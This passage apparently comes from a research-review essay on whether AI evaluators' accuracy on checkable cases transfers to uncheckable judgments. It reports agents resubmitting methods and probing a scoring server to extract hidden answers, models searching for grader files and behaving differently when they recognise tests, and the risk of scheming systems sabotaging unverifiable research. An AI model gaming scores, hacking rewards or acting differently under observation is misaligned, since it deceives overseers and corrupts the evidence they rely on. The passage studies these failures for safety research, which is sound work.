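- Agents' Last Exam covers professional tasks. Its programs accepted wrong work or rejected correct work on 27 of 82 tasks. One gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".
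- MCP-Atlas uses an AI judge for all 500 of its tasks. Given exactly the same input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47.

Zhang and colleagues did this to obtain trustworthy labels for their main experiment, in which AI agents write marking programs for tasks that have none. These programs made the opposite mistake. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the ones written with Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Comparing the AI-written programs only with the official ones wouldn't have shown how much of the disagreement came from errors in each.

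Even this careful method has limits. The researchers constructed most of the test cases as variations, and real agents may fail in ways that are harder to spot. Many cases also share a task. The 435 code changes used for SWE-bench Verified came from only 138 tasks, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 138.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description didn't mention.

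The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If every other problem were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. But auditing failures tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate finding that 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

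Unfair tests would also make some of an AI reviewer's correct approvals look like errors. But a reviewer's record could also look better than it should if the reviewer had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some of the tasks. A reviewer trained on the same material might approve a fix because it resembles the one in its training data, and its record would then be little evidence of how it judges new code.

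### Automated researchers that improved a score

A good record of producing work can look like a record of judging it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measure all ten. For each kind, five Claude agents read the literature, proposed training methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes per method. A separate program scored every result, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. They could continue for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour from the agents.

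The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements also mostly held in Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to bring out misbehaviour. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score in one run, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't see their scores and try again, and Claude's result was the best of more than 150 attempts.

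The study is good evidence that Claude can produce work that scores well when a reliable score exists. It provides little evidence about Claude's judgment, because benchmark scores determined which methods had worked. An agent could propose 149 bad methods and one good one without knowing which was good, and the scoring program would still identify it. The researchers could have tested Claude's judgment by asking it to predict each method's score before training and comparing the predictions with the results. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, using a model to forecast whether a method will succeed before anyone runs it.

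The researchers did use Claude as an evaluator in one part of the study. A monitor searched the agents' logs for cheating, and Claude reviewed what it flagged, confirming 39 cases among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Claude's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. But the 39 confirmed cases don't show how much cheating the monitor missed.

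Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They say the results may not apply to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### How far the record reaches

A good record supports a claim about cases drawn the same way as the tested ones and judged by the same version of the evaluator. For the Universal Verifier, the best-supported claim is that it approves about 8% of failures when it runs on GPT-5.2 and judges one small agent, Fara-7B, on web tasks like those in the outside set. Because this estimate is based on only about 89 failures, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

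An evaluator's error rate can change when a different agent does the work. Rosset and colleagues applied their verifier to many more runs and used its verdicts to score the benchmarks' own verifiers. On the benchmark that supplied the outside set, the benchmark's own verifier approved 23% of Fara-7B's failures but 49% of failures by an agent built on the more capable GPT-5. The exact figures are uncertain because the reference verdicts came from another AI, but the same pattern appeared on the other two benchmarks. A more capable agent's failures may look more like successes.

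How well AI systems forecast also depends on the kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how one party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Newer systems may do better on such questions, but their tournament results don't show that they do.

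A good record also doesn't automatically carry over to the next version of an evaluator. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier approved almost no failures when it ran on GPT-5.2, but about 7% when it ran on the newer GPT-5.4, which also rejected fewer successes. Changing the software around a model can matter even more. When Zhang and colleagues had one model write marking programs for τ²-bench through seven different agent programs, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. An organisation that updates its evaluator should therefore repeat the test, preferably on new cases. It can't do this for judgments that nobody can check, where a good record on other tasks is useful only if the accuracy transfers.

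## Why might that record not transfer to judgments nobody can check?

Most categories of judgment contain some cases that people can check and others that they can't. If a fraction c of the cases is checkable, and the evaluator's error rate is e_c on those and e_u on the rest, its total error rate is

c × e_c + (1 − c) × e_u.

If 60% of cases can be checked and the evaluator gets 1% of those wrong, the checkable cases add 0.6 percentage points to the total error rate. The other 40% add nothing if every verdict is right and 40 points if every verdict is wrong, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. Testing ten times as many of the checkable cases would make the 0.6 more precise, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

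An organisation can narrow the range of possible total error rates only by assuming a link between the evaluator's error rates on checkable and uncheckable cases. If the evaluator is equally accurate on both, the total is 1%. If it errs at most five times as often on the uncheckable cases, the total is at most 2.6%, and if it errs at most ten times as often, the total is at most 4.6%. An organisation that can tolerate a total of 2% therefore needs some reason to believe that the error rate on uncheckable cases is no higher than 3.5%. That reason has to come from outside the record, because the record contains no uncheckable cases.

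The range of possible overall error rates depends heavily on the share of cases that can be checked. If that share is 95% and the evaluator is wrong on 1% of those cases, its overall error rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%, which may be tolerable if the uncheckable errors aren't the serious ones. When the question is whether an experiment shows that a model isn't scheming, hardly any verdicts can be checked, so the overall error rate could be almost anything. A single case can also be only partly checkable. Tests check only some of what makes a code change correct, so an evaluator that predicts every test result correctly could still be wrong about any change that passes.

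### Checkable cases are not a random sample

An evaluator may have a different error rate on cases people can't check, because chance doesn't decide which cases those are. For example, a code change comes with tests because somebody knew what the program should do and could write it down, and a forecasting question has a definite answer because somebody gave it a deadline and a clear criterion. An evaluator can do well on such cases by comparing the work with an explicit requirement. In the remaining cases, it may have to decide what the requirement should be, which is a different skill.

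AI agents seem to be better at work that can be checked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an investigation of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security holes. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

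METR has also compared the two standards on the same work. For its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' programmers. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the programmers' tests, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that people had taken to do the original tasks.

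METR's latest comparison of this kind, from March 2026, is stronger evidence because actual maintainers gave the verdicts. The same four maintainers who accepted only 68% of the old human-written changes also reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. After adjusting for that 68% rate, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models' changes passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these had only stylistic faults, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. For 27 issues, maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

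The newest model in that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old, and its successors may do better. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR suspects better instructions would remove many of the faults.

Both comparisons concern writing code rather than judging it. But an AI reviewer that approved exactly those changes that pass the tests would have a perfect record against the tests, yet by the maintainers' standard about half of its approvals of these models' work would be wrong. A real AI reviewer might do better, since it could also read the documentation and consider the design. Giving AI reviewers the same 296 changes and comparing their verdicts with the maintainers' would test this.

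### Two rejected papers

A similar gap appears in research, where far less of the work is checkable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

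The agents did all the engineering without human help, including large literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had made poor judgments about what to try and what their results meant. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

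Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the verdicts weren't close, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Like METR's comparisons, this study mainly tested whether AI systems can produce good work. But it also provides some evidence about their judgment, because the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and in its final reviews it identified many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The AI could therefore recognise faults in its work that it failed to fix, which is some reason to think that an AI system's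 judgment can be better than its research.

The reviews were less good at showing which faults mattered. They listed fatal faults, such as relying on hand-picked examples, alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents also gave too much weight to another AI reviewer, an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good as a discerning one. Even if the subagent's verdicts count as correct on two independent papers, a record that short is compatible with wrongly approving 78% of bad papers. It also contains no evidence about how often the reviewer would reject good ones.

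### Reporting the truth or predicting what people will think

The way developers train an evaluator can also make it less accurate on uncheckable cases. They can reward the model for being right when they can check its answers, but otherwise they usually have to reward it for answers that people approve of. Developers may train the same evaluator both ways, but its record will come entirely from cases where they could reward it for being right.

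The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, explained in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge why this is hard to detect. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, but the system knows much more about what is happening than the camera shows. To get at this knowledge, people train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward it for answering correctly in cases where they are confident they know the answer.

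Two different reporters would do well in this training. One translates the information in the system into an answer. The other predicts what a human would conclude from the camera footage and gives that as its answer. They agree as long as the footage shows the real scene. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the system may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The first reporter will then answer that it is gone, while the second will answer that it is safe. People can't separate the two by adding more training cases that they understand, because both reporters give the same answers to those. If they add cases in which the photograph fooled them, they will reward the second reporter.

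An evaluator of safety research could have the same problem. Suppose it learns from expert verdicts on whether experiments show that a model is honest. It could learn to assess the experiments or to predict the experts' verdicts, and either approach will look accurate where the experts are right. The two approaches would give different verdicts on experiments that would mislead the experts, and those are the cases where an organisation would most want an independent judge.

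Predicting human judgments is sometimes enough. An exam board that wants the grades its examiners would have given, at lower cost, needs only a good prediction of those grades. Even where the correct judgment may differ from the reviewers' judgment, an evaluator that predicted its reviewers perfectly would make only the mistakes they would have made. It would therefore pass a comparison with them, although people would no longer be judging the cases, so they couldn't notice if something was wrong. But an organisation that expected better judgment than its experts can provide wouldn't get it, and couldn't tell this from the record.

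### Errors that survive review

Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. In an invented example, a model makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes the errors they catch. In the first round they catch 82 of the 100 errors, which leaves nine of each kind. After a second round, about one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain. The model now makes nine errors instead of 100, but the reviewers would catch only about 18% of them, compared with 82% at the start.

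Bowkis and colleagues warn that, for this reason, errors in AI research will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Tests can still catch subtle errors on checkable tasks, so developers can keep removing them. When a task can't be checked, developers have only reviewers' complaints to go on, and complaints fall whether the errors have gone or have only become harder to see. Someone who assumes that error rates on both kinds of task fell together could therefore be badly wrong.

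Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Their example is a research agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who knows about this mistake can correct it in seconds, but reviewers who have spent years checking human work may never have seen anything like it.

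These arguments are mostly theoretical, and how much they matter depends on the training. If developers train mainly on checkable tasks and use human approval sparingly, there is less pressure to please people. The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also harsh, whereas a crude attempt to please people would have produced flattering ones.

### When the evaluator recognises a test

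An evaluator might also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested rose from about 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also gives 20.6% for experimental models, but the summary of his talk attributes the starting figure, 1–2%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the final figure is more certain than the size of the rise. Models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

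A model's awareness of being tested appears to affect its behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that it has already influenced some alignment test results. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo couldn't finish its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because awareness made the results hard to interpret. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

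These researchers tested models for misbehaviour rather than for accuracy as judges. The problem could still be serious for an evaluator, because checkable cases tend to look like tests. They are often short and self-contained, with definite answers, whereas uncheckable cases come from real use and look like it. An evaluator that took more care over anything resembling an exam question would be more accurate on checkable cases than on others, even if it had no hidden aim.

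How much this distorts the record depends on how often the evaluator recognises a test. Suppose it errs on 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of all others, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 20.6% of test cases, its measured error rate is about 8.1%, not far from the 10% its users will get. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is only about 1.5%. So a recognition rate like OpenAI's wouldn't ruin a record on its own, but a rate close to 100% would. The published rates may also be too low, because researchers have mostly measured awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, which misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Examining the model's internals might reveal more of these cases.

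### Proxy tasks and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider whether developers could train an AI on an easier task that people can check (the "training proxy") and rely on its skill carrying over to the intended task, which nobody can check (the "true task"). In their example, the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly.

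Skill at predicting test results should carry over somewhat to judging honesty, because both involve predicting how models behave, and an AI that has learnt to predict the results may have learnt a lot about what drives that behaviour. But test results only show how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, an AI could predict the results perfectly and still be poor at judging honesty.

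According to Bowkis and colleagues, the case for relying on a proxy rests on three claims:

- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
- This link between the two tasks still holds when the AI moves from training to real use.
- The AI's performance itself doesn't deteriorate in that move.

This argument is about training, but the same claims must hold when a record on a proxy task is used as evidence for a handover. Each claim can fail separately. An AI might predict the results of honesty tests from superficial patterns, such as larger models usually passing, which wouldn't help it design a better test. Or the link might hold for today's models but break for a new model that recognises honesty tests and always passes them. The AI would still predict the results as accurately as ever, but they would no longer reveal anything about honesty. The AI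 might also predict less accurately because the new model is unlike any it has seen.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real use than about the link between the proxy and the true task, because developers can keep training an AI on the cases that come up in use. This training should help maintain the AI's performance on the proxy. It seems much less useful when the link breaks, because real use supplies new cases of the true task without the right answers.

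People often rely on untested links like these in one another. A university that hires a physicist for her published results also trusts her opinion on questions that nobody has settled. Long experience with human experts supports that trust to some extent, though good physicists were wrong about the aether. People have much less experience of how an AI system's skill on one kind of task relates to its skill on another, and an AI can have an uneven mix of skills that would be very unusual in a person. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues therefore shows that a claim of transfer needs its own evidence, not that transfer will fail. That evidence has to come from either an understanding of how AI systems generalise or some way to evaluate the true task, at least in experiments where researchers secretly know the answers.

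### Will broader training be enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. According to Bowkis and colleagues, who cite his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he expects training on an ever broader set of mostly checkable tasks to generalise to other domains. AI systems already write well even though nobody can write down a test for good prose, which seems to support his view.

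Bowkis and colleagues answer that people easily recognise good writing, so human feedback on it is reliable. AI systems could learn to write well directly from that feedback rather than from training on mathematics and code. Their reply weakens the example, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. His view would have better support if AI systems trained mostly on checkable tasks still did well at a kind of judgment where human feedback is misleading.

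METR's March comparison offers him limited support. Maintainers' acceptance rate was higher for newer models than for older ones, so the models were improving by a standard that the tests don't capture. The rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There was a clear gap between the two standards, but no firm evidence that it was growing. But developers can collect human feedback on code quality, just as they can on writing, so the improvement need not have come from checkable tasks.

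### Starting with the research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research instead of drawing a single line between checkable and uncheckable work. Some research improves a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science, people run experiments or check proofs. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about the question. He counts philosophy and futurism as conceptual, and thinks humanity has a much weaker record of making clear progress there.

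He thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science. He would automate that part first, because people are fairly good at evaluating it. The automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on evaluation, studying how AI systems generalise from tasks that people can grade well to tasks that they can't, how AI can help people judge difficult work, and how to detect scheming. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research.

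This plan is attractive because it would produce the evidence that Bowkis and colleagues say is missing. It would also let an organisation hand over judgments gradually, starting with those that have the best evidence. Carlsmith adds that companies have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, since the same problems make other kinds of work hard to automate. But he warns that the solutions might come too late for safety research.

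The plan depends on the early research being about as checkable as it looks. But routine experiments, like automated red teaming, contain hidden judgments. In the two rejected papers, the agents ran their experiments competently but drew poor conclusions from them. An automated study of generalisation could go wrong in the same way, and its mistakes would then affect every handover that relied on it. However, the original authors easily saw that the conclusions were poor. That supports Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate normal science, at least when the reviewers know the question very well and have days to spend on each paper.

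His plan also assumes that the AI systems aren't scheming, or that people can detect or prevent scheming. A scheming system could do honest work on the research that people can evaluate and sabotage the rest.

### Can flawed judges train a better one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people can train an AI to solve a problem if they can verify that it has been solved. But if they can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, he thinks training will teach the AI to exploit the flaws in their judgment. He asked Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher who hopes to hand alignment work to AI, how a foundation could train an AI to reveal its mistakes if its judges always gave the prize to essays that reassured them.

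Clymer called this objection "garbage-in, garbage-out" and answered it in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He proposed that people grade how an AI reasons rather than whether they agree with its conclusion. They would check how it updates its beliefs on new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep their opinions from affecting the grades, they would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several AIs this way under slightly different conditions. For an important decision, such as whether to deploy a model, these AIs would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate before giving a combined answer.

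In this plan, people only need to recognise good ways of improving beliefs, which is a weaker requirement than holding accurate beliefs at the start. Scientists often agree that an experiment was well designed while disagreeing about the theory it tests. Clymer also compares the AI with the people it would replace. The AI may keep some of their biases and still be worth deferring to if it reaches better conclusions than they would.

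The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can recognise good reasoning when they think its conclusion is wrong. The question about student loans doesn't provoke strong opinions, but alignment researchers have strong opinions about alignment. A nineteenth-century physicist grading an argument against the aether might well have faulted the reasoning because the conclusion seemed absurd. Clymer would have to show that good habits learnt on neutral questions carry over to contested ones, which is also a claim about transfer.

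He accepts that training might not work this way by default. An AI that has learnt to make its reasoning look good to graders could keep doing so when the graders can no longer follow that reasoning, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will be extremely sycophantic unless developers prevent it. He also says his plan fails if the AI is seriously misaligned from the start, and he thinks the human job is mostly to rule that out.

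Clymer wants developers to test the plan. They might withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data, then see whether the AI makes better forecasts than people do and discovers key results that researchers found later. An AI that succeeded would have gone beyond what its graders knew, which would be evidence against Yudkowsky's objection. But the test can only include discoveries that people have since recognised as correct. If an AI reached a true conclusion that the field still rejects, the testers would mark it wrong.

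## Can transfer itself be tested?

Clymer's proposed test, which would hide recent discoveries from an AI and see whether it makes them again, is an example of a more general design. Researchers choose tasks whose answers they can get, but develop an evaluator without those answers. They use only the help they would have on a task that nobody can check, such as easier examples or less knowledgeable supervisors. Then they stop changing the evaluator and use the answers to count its errors.

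Such an experiment tests a method of building evaluators as well as one particular evaluator. If the method still works when the answers are hidden, an organisation has some reason to use it for judgments where no answers are known.

### Four ways to hide the answers

The simplest test of transfer separates cases by difficulty. An exam board could train a grader on essays about one clear legal issue, then test it on essays that combine several. Senior examiners have graded both kinds, but the developers don't see the grades for the harder essays, so they are in the same position as someone who can check only the easy cases in a category.

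In "sandwiching", non-experts supervise an AI on a task that experts can check, so the AI sits between people who know less about the task and people who know more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trace the proposal to Ajeya Cotra (2021) and Samuel Bowman (2022). For the bar exam, people without legal training could supervise the grader, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and examiners would then grade the same essays. If the grader comes closer to the examiners' grades than its supervisors do, it has gone beyond what they could teach it. This is a fairly direct test of Yudkowsky's objection about flawed judges. But people without legal training know they lack it and may be careful as a result, whereas safety researchers may not know which of their beliefs are wrong.

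Researchers can also test the evaluator on studies that finished after its training data ended. They might ask it whether a published result held up in a replication whose outcome they already know. The evaluator can't have memorised that outcome unless an early draft or conference talk revealed it.

Another version of the test uses mathematical proofs. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, and readers can miss a gap. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, checks every step mechanically, but somebody must first translate the proof into its formal language. The evaluator can judge the ordinary-language proof now, and its judgment can be compared with the proof assistant's result after the translation. The test needs false proofs as well as sound ones, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current AI systems make.

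A failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong, because the translator may have run out of time. Testers should also record every gap the translator repairs, since a repair can hide an error in the original. Even perfect results would only cover arguments in which each step either follows or doesn't, and judging what an honesty test shows about a new model is much less clear-cut.

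### How much does weak supervision recover?

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples, and it made many mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on the flawed labels. They also trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do with full supervision.

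They summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result under weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) / (score under full supervision − weak supervisor's score).

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 75 after learning from it, and the same model scores 90 with full supervision. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the flawed labels were as useful as correct ones.

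PGR is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, the strong model in this example is wrong 25% of the time and would still be wrong 10% of the time at a PGR of 100%. PGR is also unstable when the gap between weak and full supervision is small. If the weak supervisor scores 88 and full supervision gives 90, one extra point for the weakly supervised strong model raises the PGR by 50 percentage points. Anyone considering a handover therefore needs to see all three scores, not just the PGR.

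Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and their results varied greatly between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, the strong model recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to an AI evaluator's work, since reward models do it.

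Some changes to the training helped a lot. One reinforces the strong model's confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, helped with chess but made little difference on language questions and none on preferences. No method worked consistently across all the tasks. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could find out which method suited which task, but a developer whose task can't be checked would have to guess.

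Even deciding when to stop training depended on the correct answers. Strong models often improved at first and then began to copy their supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, the researchers used the correct answers to find the best stopping point, and stopping there raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They consider this cheating and don't offer it as a method. They also say they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

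Larger students copied their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging for anyone worried that an evaluator will learn to predict human opinion instead of the truth. But Burns and colleagues point out that their models may have been bad at predicting what a weaker model would say, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Human mistakes may therefore be easier to copy. The students had also been trained on many human-level answers before the experiment began, which may have made their ability easier to bring out. A system more capable than any human won't have been trained on answers at its own level. Both differences suggest that the real problem is harder than the experiment.

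### From school questions to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, 2024) had more success with correct answers to easier questions. They used school and college science questions, mathematical word problems and general-knowledge trivia. For example, they gave a model high-school questions with answers and tested it on college questions. In some experiments, they put just eight or ten solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model.

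Their measure resembles PGR, but the baseline is the same model without examples. They found that easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. This held for models of different sizes and for several definitions of difficulty.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the strong model in the PGR example would have scored 70 without any supervision. Weak supervision then added only five of the 20 points that full supervision could add, or 25%. The PGR is higher, at 50%, because it also counts points the strong model would have scored without supervision.

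Hase and colleagues also found that a model can learn more from easy questions than from hard ones, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes. A developer who distrusts expert verdicts on difficult safety questions might therefore do better to leave those verdicts out of training.

However, accuracy fell as questions got harder, on all seven measures of difficulty that the researchers used. Models trained on easy examples did nearly as well as models trained on hard ones, but both made more mistakes on hard questions. An evaluator could thus recover 100% of the improvement and still be too inaccurate for a handover. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that easy examples become less useful when the difference in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough.

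Easy examples may work by bringing out knowledge the model already has. If so, success on a hard question depends on whether the model knows the answer, which nobody can confirm when the task is uncheckable.

### Training without any answers

By 2025, some researchers were trying to do without any human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that matched or exceeded human supervision on various crisp and fuzzy tasks. The method looks for a set of "true" and "false" labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The hope is that the correct labels fit these requirements best.

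The model may find some other pattern instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* with a range of methods, some using no answers and others using answers only to easy questions. They built datasets with difficulties that standard benchmarks often lack, and used the correct labels only for scoring.

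In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect. In another experiment, the methods had to sort public statements by whether they were factually correct, but nearly all sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness.

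The researchers also asked models to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Real collections of commands are mostly safe, so some of the training sets contained 99% or 100% safe examples. The score was the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. With these lopsided training sets, none of the methods that learnt from unlabelled commands scored above 75%. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity scored 87%, even though it was trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. This transfer depended on the model, and the score was only 67% with a smaller model from the same family.

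The methods' confidence didn't indicate which questions they were unable to judge. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims, which have no factual answer. Some methods were good at the mathematics, but all of those without full supervision were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. An organisation that let such an evaluator decide whenever it was confident would also be handing it questions that have no correct answer.

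Canavan and colleagues used open models from 2024 that didn't write out their reasoning, and they didn't test every method. Newer systems might do better on these datasets. But success on cleaner benchmarks wasn't enough to predict results on messier ones. The researchers warn that on a task no one can check, the failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### When the hidden answers leak

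*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents solve the weak supervision problem. The supervisor and student were two small open models, and their task was to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

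The agents didn't have the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the server reports exact scores. An agent can change one prediction at a time and learn each answer from whether the score rises or falls, so 501 submissions are enough to learn them all. Some agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set effectively became a tuning set, and they found that only a very strict limit, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed these tricks.

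The agents also found ways around the supervision problem. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar test cases may not expose such shortcuts, because some also worked on test questions deliberately drawn from other sources.

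The better evidence of transfer comes from tests of the agents' methods on new kinds of task, reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best method from the chat task had a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best had a PGR of 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker on code. Someone with only the chat and mathematics results could easily have expected both methods to work on code.

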